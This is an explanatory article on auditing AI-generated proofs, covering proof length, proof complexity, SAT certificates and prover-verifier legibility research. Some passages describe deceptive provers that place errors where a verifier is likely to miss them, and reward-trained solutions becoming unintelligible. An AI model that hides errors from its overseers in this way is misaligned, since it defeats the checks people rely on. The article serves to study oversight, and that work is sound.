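# Are shorter AI-generated arguments easier or harder to audit?

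## What makes an argument easy or hard to audit

AI systems write mathematical proofs, explanations of their answers and changes to software faster than people can check them. An overseer with limited time or computing power, which may be a person or a weaker AI model, still has to decide whether to accept each output. Auditing an argument means checking whether it contains an error that matters.

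Either a short or a long argument can usually support the same conclusion. A short argument takes less time to read, but it may omit information the reader needs, or pack so much into one line that an error is hard to see. Each step of a long argument may be easy to check, but the reader may run out of time before reaching the faulty one.

Mathematicians already face this problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) called the proofs dense and unreadable, and warned that readers would run out of attention before they had separated the good results from the rest. Both have criticized formal verification for nearly fifty years, and their paper is a polemic, but others also worry about the effort that checking takes. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the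 new normal* (2026) belongs to a series on how AI makes papers easy to produce while refereeing them remains a lot of work. It reports that a search for counterexamples in 656 papers, all posted to the preprint server arXiv before August 2026, found a central claim that needed reworking in about 6% of them and an error that was simple to fix in another 30%.

### Why models write short arguments or long ones

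Many current models reason in writing before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, consists of tokens (words or fragments of words), and generating each token uses computing power. Developers therefore have a reason to shorten it, often with a length penalty, a term in the training reward that favours shorter outputs. Models may also learn to be brief if they are trained on ratings from people who rate long answers poorly. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) presents a method that cut reasoning length by up to 52.9% on eight benchmarks while mean accuracy rose by up to 3.8%. According to the paper, a length penalty spread evenly over the text fails to separate essential steps from superfluous ones. The accuracy figure measures only the model's answers, so it doesn't show whether a reader could still check the reasoning.

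Other pressures favour longer arguments. Models tend to do better on multi-step problems when they write out intermediate work. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) cites an experiment in which longer worked examples in the prompt improved performance, and even incorrect examples helped if they were long enough. It objects that changing the prompt alters what the model writes as well as how much, so such experiments cannot show that length itself caused the improvement. Training often rewards only the final answer. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, that single reward applies to the whole reasoning text, so necessary and unnecessary steps earn the same credit. An answer that merely looks thorough may also impress a grader who does not read all of it.

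In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. The solutions grew longer as the model began solving each question in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as training went on. Extra length alone would make judging harder under such a tight limit, so the result does not separate the effect of length from that of the strange style.

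### How to tell a good audit from a bad one

The catch rate is the share of flawed arguments, or of flawed steps, that the overseer identifies. A false alarm is a correct argument or step that the overseer marks as wrong. Both matter, because an overseer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100% but doesn't separate correct arguments from flawed ones.

A checker's catch rate can vary separately from its precision, the share of flagged texts that really are wrong. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had a small model judge reasoning that larger models had written about law-school logic puzzles, some of it with deliberately inserted errors. Between the easiest and the hardest of the larger models to check, the small model's catch rate differed by only 0.18, while its precision differed by 0.80. Which model wrote the reasoning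 therefore had far more effect on how far the small model's flags could be trusted than on how many errors it caught.

Theorists describe the same concerns in terms of a prover, which produces an argument, and a verifier, which checks it. Completeness means that, for correct claims, the prover can produce arguments that the verifier accepts. Soundness means that the verifier accepts no argument for a false claim. In Kirchner and colleagues' version, the verifier scores each solution 1 to accept it or 0 to reject it. Completeness then requires that the helpful prover's solution to every problem is correct and scores 1. Soundness requires that every incorrect solution scores 0, whichever prover of the same model family wrote it. Neither people nor neural networks meet these conditions exactly, so in experiments the researchers settle for a verifier that accepts most correct solutions and few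 wrong ones from a prover trained to deceive. Deceptive solutions are harder to catch than honest mistakes, since the prover can look for errors that the verifier tends to miss.

Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow an argument well enough to spot its errors. A student or a small AI model may be unable to follow a proof that a specialist finds legible.

### Three ways to shorten an argument

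If the same twenty lines occur five times in a proof with different names in them, the writer can remove the repetition by proving them once as a lemma (a small result used inside a larger proof) and applying the lemma five times. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026), in *Apply All, Prove Once*, find this kind of repetition in the proofs produced by SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of yes-or-no constraints can all hold together. These proofs can run to hundreds of millions of steps, many of which repeat one pattern with different variables.

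A writer can also skip steps, which the reader then has to reconstruct. Roytburg and colleagues give the extreme example of a chain of thought that reads only "the answer is 5", which has no repetition or detours but also no reasoning to check. Smaller omissions are common. The same researchers gave much smaller models partial reasoning from twelve larger ones and measured how often the small models reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve and wrote the fourth-shortest reasoning, but it came eleventh on this test. This ranking is only indirect evidence about auditing, because continuing an argument is a different task from finding an error in one.

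A writer can also shorten an argument by finding a stronger idea that settles many cases at once. The new argument doesn't need the steps that were dropped, so the reader has no gap to fill. But the reader must understand the idea and confirm that it applies.

A count of words or tokens does not distinguish these changes, and it does not show how much of an argument someone must read at one time. Suppose an argument of 1,000 steps is divided into 50 modules of 20 steps, each with stated premises and a stated conclusion so that a reader can check it on its own. The overseer never has to keep more than 20 steps in mind, plus the statements that connect the modules. A two-page proof whose last line depends on every earlier line is far shorter but may be harder to take in. Dividing an argument into modules lets several overseers share the work, or one overseer stop and resume, although it does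 not reduce the total work.

### The mutilated chessboard

In 1946, the philosopher Max Black posed a puzzle that has both a very short solution and a very long one. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from an 8×8 chessboard, can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, exactly cover the 62 squares that remain? The dominoes have the same total area as those squares, so comparing areas can't settle the question.

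*Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, by Heule, Kiesl and Biere, gives the short proof in a few lines, using the colours of the squares. Every domino covers one black and one white square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, which dominoes cannot cover.

An auditor has four things to check:

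- Adjacent squares always differ in colour, so a domino covers one of each wherever it lies.
- The missing corners share a colour. They are seven rows and seven columns apart, which makes 14 changes of colour, an even number.
- A full board has 32 squares of each colour, so the cut board has 32 and 30.
- An exact covering would need 31 of each.

Each check takes seconds, but a mistake in any of them invalidates the proof. Suppose someone offers the same proof for a board missing two corners on the same side. Those corners are seven squares apart and differ in colour, so the second check fails. The conclusion is also false, because three dominoes fill the six squares left in that row and four fill each of the other seven rows. A reader who recognised the famous proof and accepted it without checking would miss the error.

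The long proof is a search through every placement. It picks an uncovered square, lists the dominoes that could cover it (at most four), and continues with each in turn until some square has no possible domino. The auditor must check that every dead end is a real one and that every branching point lists all the options. These checks need no insight, but there are a great many of them, and a missing branch is easy to overlook because nothing on the page shows that it is missing. Solvers save work by generalising from failures. In an example from Heule and colleagues, a solver gets stuck with 30 dominoes on the board, works out that 14 of them already make a covering impossible, and rules out every placement that contains those 14. The auditor then also has to confirm that those 14 are enough to rule out a covering.

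In *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures*, McCarthy (1964) conjectured that the mutilated chessboard puzzle would be very difficult for proof programs, and he was right about methods based on search. Dantchev and Riis (2000), in *A Tough Nut for Tree Resolution*, proved that the number of steps one standard form of case analysis needs grows exponentially with the size of the board. Bryant and colleagues report that the solver Kissat writes a proof of over 65 million clauses for a 20×20 board, where each clause rules out some combination of placements. The colouring proof is as short for that board as for the ordinary one.

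The encoding that solvers receive has no colours in it, but Heule and colleagues found a different short argument by studying proofs that a solver had produced. Two horizontal dominoes, one directly below the other, cover the same four squares as two vertical dominoes side by side. So if any covering exists, there is also one without such a horizontal pair, and the search can ignore all placements that contain one. With this swap and a similar one, the proof for the 20×20 board takes 7,598 steps. The auditor has fewer cases to read but must also check that each swap covers exactly the same squares and that repeated swaps cannot lead back to an earlier arrangement.

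Bryant and colleagues shorten the proof with a stronger idea and then by removing repetition, and they report the two effects separately. The stronger idea is a running count. They give each horizontal domino that crosses from one column to the next a weight of 1 or 2, depending on its position, and keep only the remainder when the sum is divided by 3. The remainder starts at 2 and stays the same from column to column, which leads to a contradiction at the far edge. They compare proof sizes in DRAT, a standard format with formally verified checkers. In DRAT, the earlier methods they cite all produce proofs of more than a million clauses for boards of 50×50 and larger. These include the proof based on swaps, which at 50×50 has only 91,665 steps in its own, more powerful format, but 18.8 million after Heule and colleagues converted it to DRAT. Proofs based on the count stay below a million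 clauses up to about 140×140. Because the reasoning is nearly the same in every part of the board, the researchers then divide the board into blocks and prove a few lemmas that cover them all. At 1,000×1,000, this makes the count-based proof more than nine times smaller.

Skipping steps gives the shortest text, "Impossible, by colouring." That is enough for a reader who knows the trick. McCarthy observed in a later paper on creative solutions that whether the bare idea of a solution is adequate depends on the background of the person or program that has to complete it. But the same three words would look just as good for a board with two corners missing from the same side, where they are wrong.

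### A model with 100 steps

The method of shortening an argument matters because the chance of finding an error depends on both the number of steps and the number of checks each step takes. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one of them wrong, and the overseer can make 10 checks. If one check settles one step, the chance of finding the error is 10%. In general, if there are n steps that take c checks each and the overseer can make B checks, the chance is B/(n × c), up to a maximum of 100%.

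| Version of the argument | Steps | Checks per step | Steps the overseer can examine | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Stronger idea | 20 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| Skipped steps | 20 | 5 | 2 | 10% |
| Repetition removed | 25 | 1 | 10 | 40% |

An overseer with 10 checks can examine half of the 20-step version that uses a stronger idea. In the 20-step version that skips steps, each line takes five checks to rebuild, so 10 checks cover only two lines and the catch rate is 10%, the same as for the original argument. If rebuilding a line took ten checks, the catch rate would fall to 5%.

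The last row assumes that the original was five copies of a 20-step pattern, which the writer has replaced with one 20-step lemma and five lines that apply it. The gain depends on where the error was. A slip in a single copy becomes a slip in one of the five lines and is four times as easy to find. Removing the repetition doesn't make a mistake in the pattern itself easier to find, because that mistake was in all five copies, and 10 random checks of the original would have hit at least one instance about 42% of the time.

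A clean audit is also weaker evidence of soundness than it may seem. If the overseer starts out thinking the argument is as likely to be flawed as sound, and then finds no flaws in 10 checks, the chance that it is flawed drops from 50% to 47% for the original and to 33% for the version with the stronger idea.

These figures rest on several assumptions:

- Each flawed version contains exactly one wrong step. If every step carried the same risk of error, shorter arguments would also be flawed less often.
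- The overseer chooses steps at random and learns nothing from one about the others.
- Every check of a wrong step exposes it.
- The overseer never marks a correct step as wrong.

Assuming that every check succeeds most favours arguments that use strong ideas, which can be hard to judge. If the overseer recognises a flaw in one of the 20 dense steps only one time in five, the catch rate falls from 50% to 10% and the short argument loses its advantage. Allowing for false alarms favours short arguments. An overseer who reads every step and wrongly objects to 2% of the correct ones will raise at least one false alarm on 87% of correct 100-step arguments, but on only 33% of correct 20-step arguments.

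Checking randomly selected steps protects the overseer against a dishonest prover as long as all steps are equally easy to check, because an error is then equally likely to be caught wherever the prover puts it. When some steps are harder to check, the prover can put the error in one of those.

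## How short a proof can be, and what a short proof costs to check

Proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be, assumes a checker that makes no mistakes, so an audit requires only the time it takes to go through the proof. Most results concern propositional logic, where every variable is either true or false and formulas join variables with "and", "or" and "not". A tautology is a formula that is true whatever values its variables take.

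### What counts as a proof

Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow gave the standard definition of a proof system in the 1970s. Krajíček (2019), in *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, presents a proof system as a function f that a computer can calculate in polynomial time and whose outputs are exactly the tautologies. If f(w) = A, then the string w is a proof of A. In practice f is a checker that reads w and returns the formula w proves, or a trivial tautology if w is not a valid proof. The system is sound because every output is a tautology, and complete because every tautology is an output.

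"Polynomial time" means that, for some fixed numbers c and k, the checker finishes within c × L^k steps on a proof of L symbols. Within one system, a shorter proof therefore has a smaller bound on its checking time. If k is 2, halving the length cuts the bound to a quarter. The bound is only an upper limit, so a short proof may still take longer to check than a long one. Also, c and k differ between systems, so the shorter of two proofs in different systems may not be faster to check.

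The definition puts no limit on how long the shortest proof of a tautology may be. Cook and Reckhow proved that a system with polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies exists exactly when NP = coNP. This equality would mean that whenever the "yes" answers to a kind of question have short, checkable certificates, its "no" answers do too. Most researchers believe that NP and coNP differ. If so, no proof system has short proofs of all tautologies.

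### Four pigeons and three holes

The standard test case is the pigeonhole principle: n + 1 pigeons cannot each have a hole to themselves if there are only n holes. Take pigeons A, B, C and D and holes 1, 2 and 3, and let A1 stand for "pigeon A is in hole 1". To prove the principle by contradiction, suppose that the pigeons do fit. Then 22 clauses (lists of alternatives joined by "or") must all hold. Four of them put each pigeon in some hole:

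- A1 or A2 or A3
- B1 or B2 or B3
- C1 or C2 or C3
- D1 or D2 or D3

The other 18 keep any two pigeons out of the same hole:

| Hole 1 | Hole 2 | Hole 3 |
|---|---|---|
| not A1 or not B1 | not A2 or not B2 | not A3 or not B3 |
| not A1 or not C1 | not A2 or not C2 | not A3 or not C3 |
| not A1 or not D1 | not A2 or not D2 | not A3 or not D3 |
| not B1 or not C1 | not B2 or not C2 | not B3 or not C3 |
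| not B1 or not D1 | not B2 or not D2 | not B3 or not D3 |
| not C1 or not D1 | not C2 or not D2 | not C3 or not D3 |

Resolution is a proof system with a single rule. If one clause contains a variable and another contains its negation, the rule removes both and joins the rest of the two clauses into a new clause. A refutation proves that the clauses contradict each other. It ends with the empty clause, which has no alternatives left and so cannot be true.

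Case analysis translates directly into resolution. Suppose A is in hole 1, B in hole 2 and C in hole 3. In ordinary language, D has nowhere to go. In resolution this takes three steps:

1. "D1 or D2 or D3" and "not A1 or not D1" give "not A1 or D2 or D3".
2. Adding "not B2 or not D2" gives "not A1 or not B2 or D3".
3. Adding "not C3 or not D3" gives "not A1 or not B2 or not C3".

The last clause rules out the case. There are six ways to put A, B and C in different holes, and each needs three such steps. Further steps combine the results to rule out every position of C, then of B, then of A, for a total of 48 steps. Raz's *P ≠ NP, Propositional Proof Complexity, and Resolution Lower Bounds* describes the same correspondence in the opposite direction. A refutation read backwards from the empty clause is a search that checks the value of one variable at a time, and each branch stops at an original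 clause that those values violate.

With 20 holes, this case analysis would take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ steps. Most of them are repetition, because the argument depends only on which holes are full, not on which pigeons fill them. A better resolution proof derives one clause for each set of holes. For example, "A3 or B3 or C3" means that A, B and C cannot all fit into holes 1 and 2. This proof takes 36 steps for 3 holes and about 121 million for 20, and its length still roughly doubles with each extra hole. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution cannot do much better. For some constant c > 0 and all large enough n, every resolution refutation for n holes has at least 2^(cn) clauses. Raz later proved that the length stays exponential in a power of n however many pigeons there are, although more pigeons make the principle more obvious to a person.

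*On the Complexity of Finding Narrow Proofs* (2012) notes that most leading SAT solvers search for resolution refutations. Such a solver cannot finish in fewer steps than its refutation has.

### The same proof by counting

A person would just count the pigeons and the holes. The cutting planes system can do this because its lines are inequalities between whole numbers. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "A1 or A2 or A3" becomes A1 + A2 + A3 ≥ 1, and "not A1 or not B1" becomes A1 + B1 ≤ 1. The rules let the writer add inequalities, multiply them by positive whole numbers, and divide them. When a division leaves whole numbers on the left of a "≤" and a fraction on the right, the writer may round the fraction down. For hole 1, the argument goes as follows:

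1. Add A1 + B1 ≤ 1, A1 + C1 ≤ 1 and B1 + C1 ≤ 1 to get 2A1 + 2B1 + 2C1 ≤ 3.
2. Divide by 2 and round 1.5 down: A1 + B1 + C1 ≤ 1.
3. Double this and add A1 + D1 ≤ 1, B1 + D1 ≤ 1 and C1 + D1 ≤ 1 to get 3A1 + 3B1 + 3C1 + 3D1 ≤ 5.
4. Divide by 3 and round down: A1 + B1 + C1 + D1 ≤ 1.

The same steps work for holes 2 and 3, so all 12 variables add up to at most 3. But adding the four pigeon inequalities shows that the same total is at least 4, which is a contradiction. For 20 holes the method needs just under 5,000 lines, even if each addition combines only two inequalities.

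Frege systems, the kind of logic found in many textbooks, allow any propositional formula as a line and have a finite list of rules, such as inferring q from p and "if p then q". Extended Frege also lets the writer name a formula and use the name from then on. Cook and Reckhow found an extended Frege proof of the pigeonhole principle that turns an arrangement of four pigeons in three holes into one of three pigeons in two holes, by removing pigeon D and moving any pigeon in hole 3 to D's old hole. The new variable for "A is in hole 1" stands for "A1 or (A3 and D1)". Repeating the step puts two pigeons in one hole.

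Without names, these formulas have to be written out in full. Each new variable is defined from three older ones, so after the 19 rounds needed for 20 holes, one formula would contain more than a billion occurrences of variables. The number of symbols is then no longer polynomial, although the number of steps still is. Krajíček explains that moving from Frege to extended Frege amounts to measuring a proof by its steps instead of its symbols. In 1987 Samuel Buss found a different proof, which uses formulas for counting and has polynomial total size even in a plain Frege system.

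Buss's proof needs formulas that nest "and" and "or" more deeply as n grows. If a Frege system limits the nesting to a fixed depth d, the proofs become exponentially long again. *Lower Bounds on Inverse Cellular Automata via Proof Complexity* (Kapytka, 2026) gives a lower bound of 2^(n^δ) on their length, for any δ between 0 and 5^(−d) and all large enough n. The result goes back to Miklós Ajtai.

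### What the stronger system costs the auditor

| System | A line can be | The auditor checks that | Pigeonhole proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | A clause | One variable cancels and the rest is copied correctly | Exponential |
| Cutting planes | A linear inequality | The sums, divisions and rounding are right | Polynomial |
| Frege | Any formula | The lines fit the pattern of a rule | Polynomial |
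| Extended Frege | Any formula, with named parts | The lines fit, and each name is new and does not refer to itself | Polynomial |

An auditor must have reason to trust the rules of a richer system. Rounding is valid only because each variable is a whole number. If fractions were allowed, setting every variable to 1/3 would satisfy all 22 inequalities, so there would be no contradiction. The counting proof therefore depends on the rounding rule, which resolution doesn't have.

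A new definition can be legal and still not do what the writer needs. Suppose someone shortened "A1 or (A3 and D1)" to "A1 or A3", and did the same for the other pigeons. If A were in hole 3 and B in hole 1, the new arrangement would put both in hole 1. A formal checker would reject the later step that needs the pigeons to be in separate holes. A person who had read the new variable as "A's new hole" might accept that step.

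The rules can also come from a much larger theory. Krajíček describes how to turn a sound first-order theory into a propositional proof system. To prove A in that system, one proves within the theory that A is a tautology. Checking time is still polynomial in the length of the proof, but the auditor has to trust every axiom of the theory.

In the extreme case, checking one step of a short proof is as hard as solving the original problem. In *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems*, de Rezende, Ghannane and colleagues (2026) study systems in which a line may follow from any two earlier lines that imply it. If one line can hold the whole formula, the writer can join all the clauses together and then declare a contradiction. This proof has about as many lines as the formula has clauses, but the auditor must solve the original problem to check the last line.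 The researchers note that such systems do not guarantee efficient checking. They also show that if the size of the lines is limited and each derived line is used only once, some formulas require proofs of more than polynomial length. The three-word proof for the mutilated chessboard, "Impossible, by colouring", is also short because it leaves the reasoning to the reader.

### Lemmas and stronger axioms

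In formal logic, the cut rule lets a proof use lemmas. Given a proof of lemma L and a proof of theorem T that assumes L, the rule allows us to conclude T. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that every proof in first-order logic (which adds "for all" and "there exists" to propositional logic) can be rewritten without this rule. In Gentzen's system, the rewritten proof contains only formulas built from parts of the theorem, so an auditor meets no ideas that aren't already in the theorem's statement.

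Removing lemmas can make a proof much longer. Suppose a proof has 30 lemmas, each of which uses the previous one twice. Replacing every use with a full proof copies the proof of the first lemma 2²⁹ times, or about 537 million. The growth is at most exponential in propositional logic, but in first-order logic no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds it, as Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed in 1979. Removing lemmas can therefore spare the reader a few unfamiliar ideas but make the proof too long for any computer to store.

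Stronger axioms can shorten proofs even more. In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorems have a proof of length n in a stronger system of arithmetic but only proofs longer than f(n) in the weaker one.

Adding an axiom can make a proof much shorter. Let S be a consistent system of arithmetic, and consider the sentence "this sentence has no proof in S shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If it had such a proof, S could also prove by direct calculation that the proof exists, which would make the sentence false and S inconsistent. So the sentence has no proof that short, which makes it true. S can prove it by checking every shorter string, but that proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. If "S is consistent" is added as an axiom, the reasoning in this paragraph becomes a proof of ordinary length. The auditor avoids reading an impossibly long proof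 by accepting one more axiom, and the short proof is only as convincing as that axiom.

Krajíček cautions that such speed-up results rely on the constructions behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, and give no insight into the lengths of propositional proofs.

### Why short proofs are hard to find

Even if a short proof exists, the prover may have no practical way to find it. In *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, Atserias and Müller (2019) prove that unless P = NP, no algorithm can find resolution refutations in time polynomial in the size of the formula and the length of its shortest refutation.

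Atserias and Müller's proof starts from a set of clauses F and builds a second formula, which asserts that F has a resolution refutation of a certain length. If some assignment makes all of F true, the second formula is easy to refute. Resolution preserves truth, so under that assignment every line of the supposed refutation must contain something true, but the last line is empty. If no assignment makes all of F true, they show that a strengthened version of the second formula has only exponentially long refutations, or none. A fast method for finding short refutations would therefore decide whether F is satisfiable, an NP-complete problem. *Automating Cutting Planes is NP-Hard* (2020) extends this result to cutting planes, the system with the short counting proof.

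An overseer who asks an AI for a short proof and gets a long one should therefore not take that as evidence that the AI is hiding something. But the theorem is about the hardest cases, and AI systems now find many proofs that people could not. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow admits that in 2022 he had not imagined AI would find proofs itself within five years.

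A proof can also be valid without showing why its conclusion holds. *The Proof Analysis Problem* (Arteche, Atserias and colleagues, 2025) studies proofs that a formula has no short resolution refutation. The formula may be satisfiable, and so have no refutation at all, or it may be unsatisfiable but hard to refute. If the proof is itself a short resolution proof, the formula must be satisfiable, and the paper gives an efficient algorithm for extracting a satisfying assignment from the proof. If the proof is in extended Frege, a stronger system, the assignment can be hard to extract, and deciding which explanation is right is NP-complete, even though checking the proof is still easy. This difference matters only to an auditor who wants to know why the conclusion is true, since the resolution proof may provide the reason when the extended Frege proof does not.

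### What changed when the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

Haken's bound, the bound for Frege proofs of fixed depth, and the results on lemmas and speed-up don't depend on any unproved assumptions about computation. Results on how hard proofs are to find usually do depend on such assumptions, and one common assumption turned out to be false in October 2026.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that, for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of clauses, each with three alternatives, can all be true at once. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's new algorithm has an exponent of order n log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than n. Proofs that assumed ETH no longer establish their conclusions, though those conclusions may still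 be true.

| Result | Assumption | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle are exponentially long | None | Proved |
| No polynomial-time method finds near-shortest resolution proofs | P ≠ NP | Assumption still open |
| No method does so in time 2^(n^o(1)) | NP problems cannot all be solved in such time | Assumption still open |
| No polynomial-time method does so for tree-like resolution | Certain classes in parameterized complexity differ | Assumption still open, but ETH no longer supports it |
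| No method does so in time n^((log log n)^0.14) | ETH | Assumption false |

The second and third results are from Atserias and Müller. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), Fortnow reported that P versus NP was still open. The third result also still holds, because its assumption concerns algorithms far faster than the new one, with exponents smaller than any fixed power of n.

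Tree-like resolution, which cannot reuse a derived clause, needs its own assumption because a method that takes slightly more than polynomial time is already known. The last result, by Mertz and colleagues, is the most directly affected. An equivalence in Arteche and colleagues' paper also loses its hypothesis, a version of ETH for circuits, but the results on extracting and hiding assignments do not depend on it.

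The refutation makes no practical difference to anyone who has to find or check a proof today. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

### How far this applies to real readers

Proof complexity treats two systems as equally strong if proofs in each can be translated into the other with at most polynomial growth. This allows a translation to square a proof's length, so 1,000 lines may become a million. At one line a minute, a person could read the shorter proof in about 17 hours, but the longer one would take more than eight years of full-time work. The theory is useful for identifying exponential differences, which make a proof too long for anyone to read, but not for the factors of ten or a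 hundred that often decide whether a person can finish an audit.

The ideal checker also rejects any proof with a missing step, whereas a human or AI reader usually tries to fill the gap. The reader then has to search for a proof as well as check one, and searching is the part that can be hard. If the reader can't fill the gap, the step may be false, or it may be true but hard to prove.

Checking every line does not guarantee understanding either. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on an early manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He gave up on fully understanding some other famous proofs and relied on their authors and, he hoped, on other readers. These are one researcher's memories, but the theory does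 not account for readers who, like him, tire and trust other people.

The proof that refuted ETH had the opposite problem. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a Chinese news report, the proof assistant Lean had verified the result, but Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis, called the first version OpenAI sent completely unreadable. He and his colleagues prepared a clearer version before the release. Other researchers soon posted simpler proofs, which Fortnow says aimed for simplicity rather than the best bound. Proving a weaker result can make an argument easier to follow, which helps an auditor who doesn't need the stronger one.

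One advantage real readers have over the ideal checker is that they can use what they know about the subject to decide where to look. Suppose an AI offers a proof that three pigeons cannot fit into three holes. A program checks the steps in order and finds the faulty one, whether the proof uses resolution or counting. A person reading the counting version can go straight to the totals, which should be at least 3 and at most 3, and see that they don't contradict each other. In the resolution version, no line contains a total, and the faulty step looks much like the others.

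## Exhaustive and shortened proofs that a computer checks

A proof-checking program applies the same rules to every line, so a longer proof only requires more time and storage. People still have to audit everything the check depends on but doesn't verify, which can be short even when the proof is very long.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with no complete triple in either. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that they cannot. Such a split exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included.

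A computer can check a split of the first 7,824 numbers in a second by going through the triples. Ruling out a split for 7,825 is much harder, because there are 2^7825 ways to divide the numbers. Heule and colleagues gave each number a variable, true for one group and false for the other. The triple 3, 4, 5 then becomes two clauses, "x3 or x4 or x5" and "not x3 or not x4 or not x5", which put at least one of the three numbers in each group. The proof has three parts:

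- A simplification. If a number occurs in only one triple, it can always go into whichever group breaks that triple up, so the proof drops the triple. The proof also puts 2,520 in the first group, which loses nothing because the groups are interchangeable.
- A million cases. Each case fixes the groups of between 12 and 49 numbers, and a SAT solver proves that no split fits.
- A proof that the million cases cover every possibility.

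A reader of the long chessboard proof could easily overlook a missing branch. Here a program confirms that no case is missing.

Finding the proof took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 cores, and checking it took about 16,000 hours. Apart from the checker, people have to read only the 19 lines of code that generate the original clauses.

Even after compression the proof filled 14 terabytes, so the researchers published a 68-gigabyte certificate that lists the cases but omits the proof of each one. An auditor can regenerate the missing proofs with a solver in about 13,000 hours and then check them in another 16,000, so the shorter certificate nearly doubles the auditor's work.

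Heule and colleagues write that such proofs are, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". They did find a short reason why the splits stop at 7,825. Once 2,520 is in the first group, every valid split of the first 7,824 numbers puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², adding 7,825 to either group completes a triple. Anyone can check that arithmetic in a minute, but the claim about every valid split still depends on a computer search. They leave open whether the whole theorem has a proof that people can read.

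### How hints replace searching

The solver wrote its proof in DRAT, a format in which each line adds a clause or deletes one. The line gives no reason for the new clause, so the checker has to find one. The later LRAT format includes the reason. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with four clauses that contradict each other:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
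4. not x or not y

In DRAT, the proof consists of the clause "x" followed by the empty clause. To check "x", the program assumes "not x" and searches for a clause with only one alternative left. It finds clause 1, which forces y to be true. It searches again and finds that clause 2 has no alternatives left, so "not x" is impossible. It then has to search the same way for a contradiction that justifies the empty clause.

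LRAT adds the numbers of the clauses to use, in order:

| Line | New clause | Hints | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 | Assumes "not x", gets y from clause 1, finds clause 2 false |
| 6 | (empty) | 5, 3, 4 | Gets x from clause 5, gets y from clause 3, finds clause 4 false |

The checker looks up each clause and never searches. Nobody has to trust the hints, because a wrong hint makes the check fail.

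The saving is trivial with four clauses. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016) introduced LRAT in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*. They point out that a single DRAT line may require thousands of forced values, and the checker has to find the clause behind each one.

Both formats also allow a line that doesn't follow from the earlier clauses, as long as adding it cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. In an example by Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, a proof about four variables adds the clause "a". If "a" is false in a solution, switching it to true can only break clauses that contain "not a". One of these is "not a or not b or c", so the checker must show that "not b or c" already holds whenever "a" is false. It assumes "not a", "b" and "not c". The hints point to "a or c or d", which forces "d" to be true, and then to "a or not b or not d", which these values make false. Two other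 clauses contain "not a", and each has its own hints. The checker goes through the formula once to check that the hints cover all such clauses.

Hints make the text longer but each step easier to check, while skipping steps does the opposite. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes this trade-off in the Pythagorean triples proof, using GRIT, the format on which LRAT builds. Adding hints increased the proof from 175 to 389 terabytes. The checker needed at most 67 megabytes of memory, compared with 1.59 gigabytes for drat-trim, the program that added the hints. It was also simple enough for its developers to verify formally. However, it took 2,608 processor days, three times as long as adding the hints.

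According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), LRAT checking can now be faster than solving. Philipp's formally verified LRAT checker is as fast as the fastest unverified one on a single thread and faster on eight.

A simple checker matters because complicated programs contain mistakes. Philipp found defects in three proof checkers, including drat-trim, that could make them accept invalid proofs. He also found defects in five solvers, four of which reported contradictions where none existed. The fifth produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it was given. When drat-trim only supplies hints, a verified checker still tests the result, so a mistake in drat-trim cannot cause a false claim to be accepted.

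### A one-line proof in Lean

SAT certificates suit problems that fit into true-or-false variables. For most other mathematics, people and AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs as code in a proof assistant such as Lean. A part of Lean called the kernel checks the finished proof. The following theorem says that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

```
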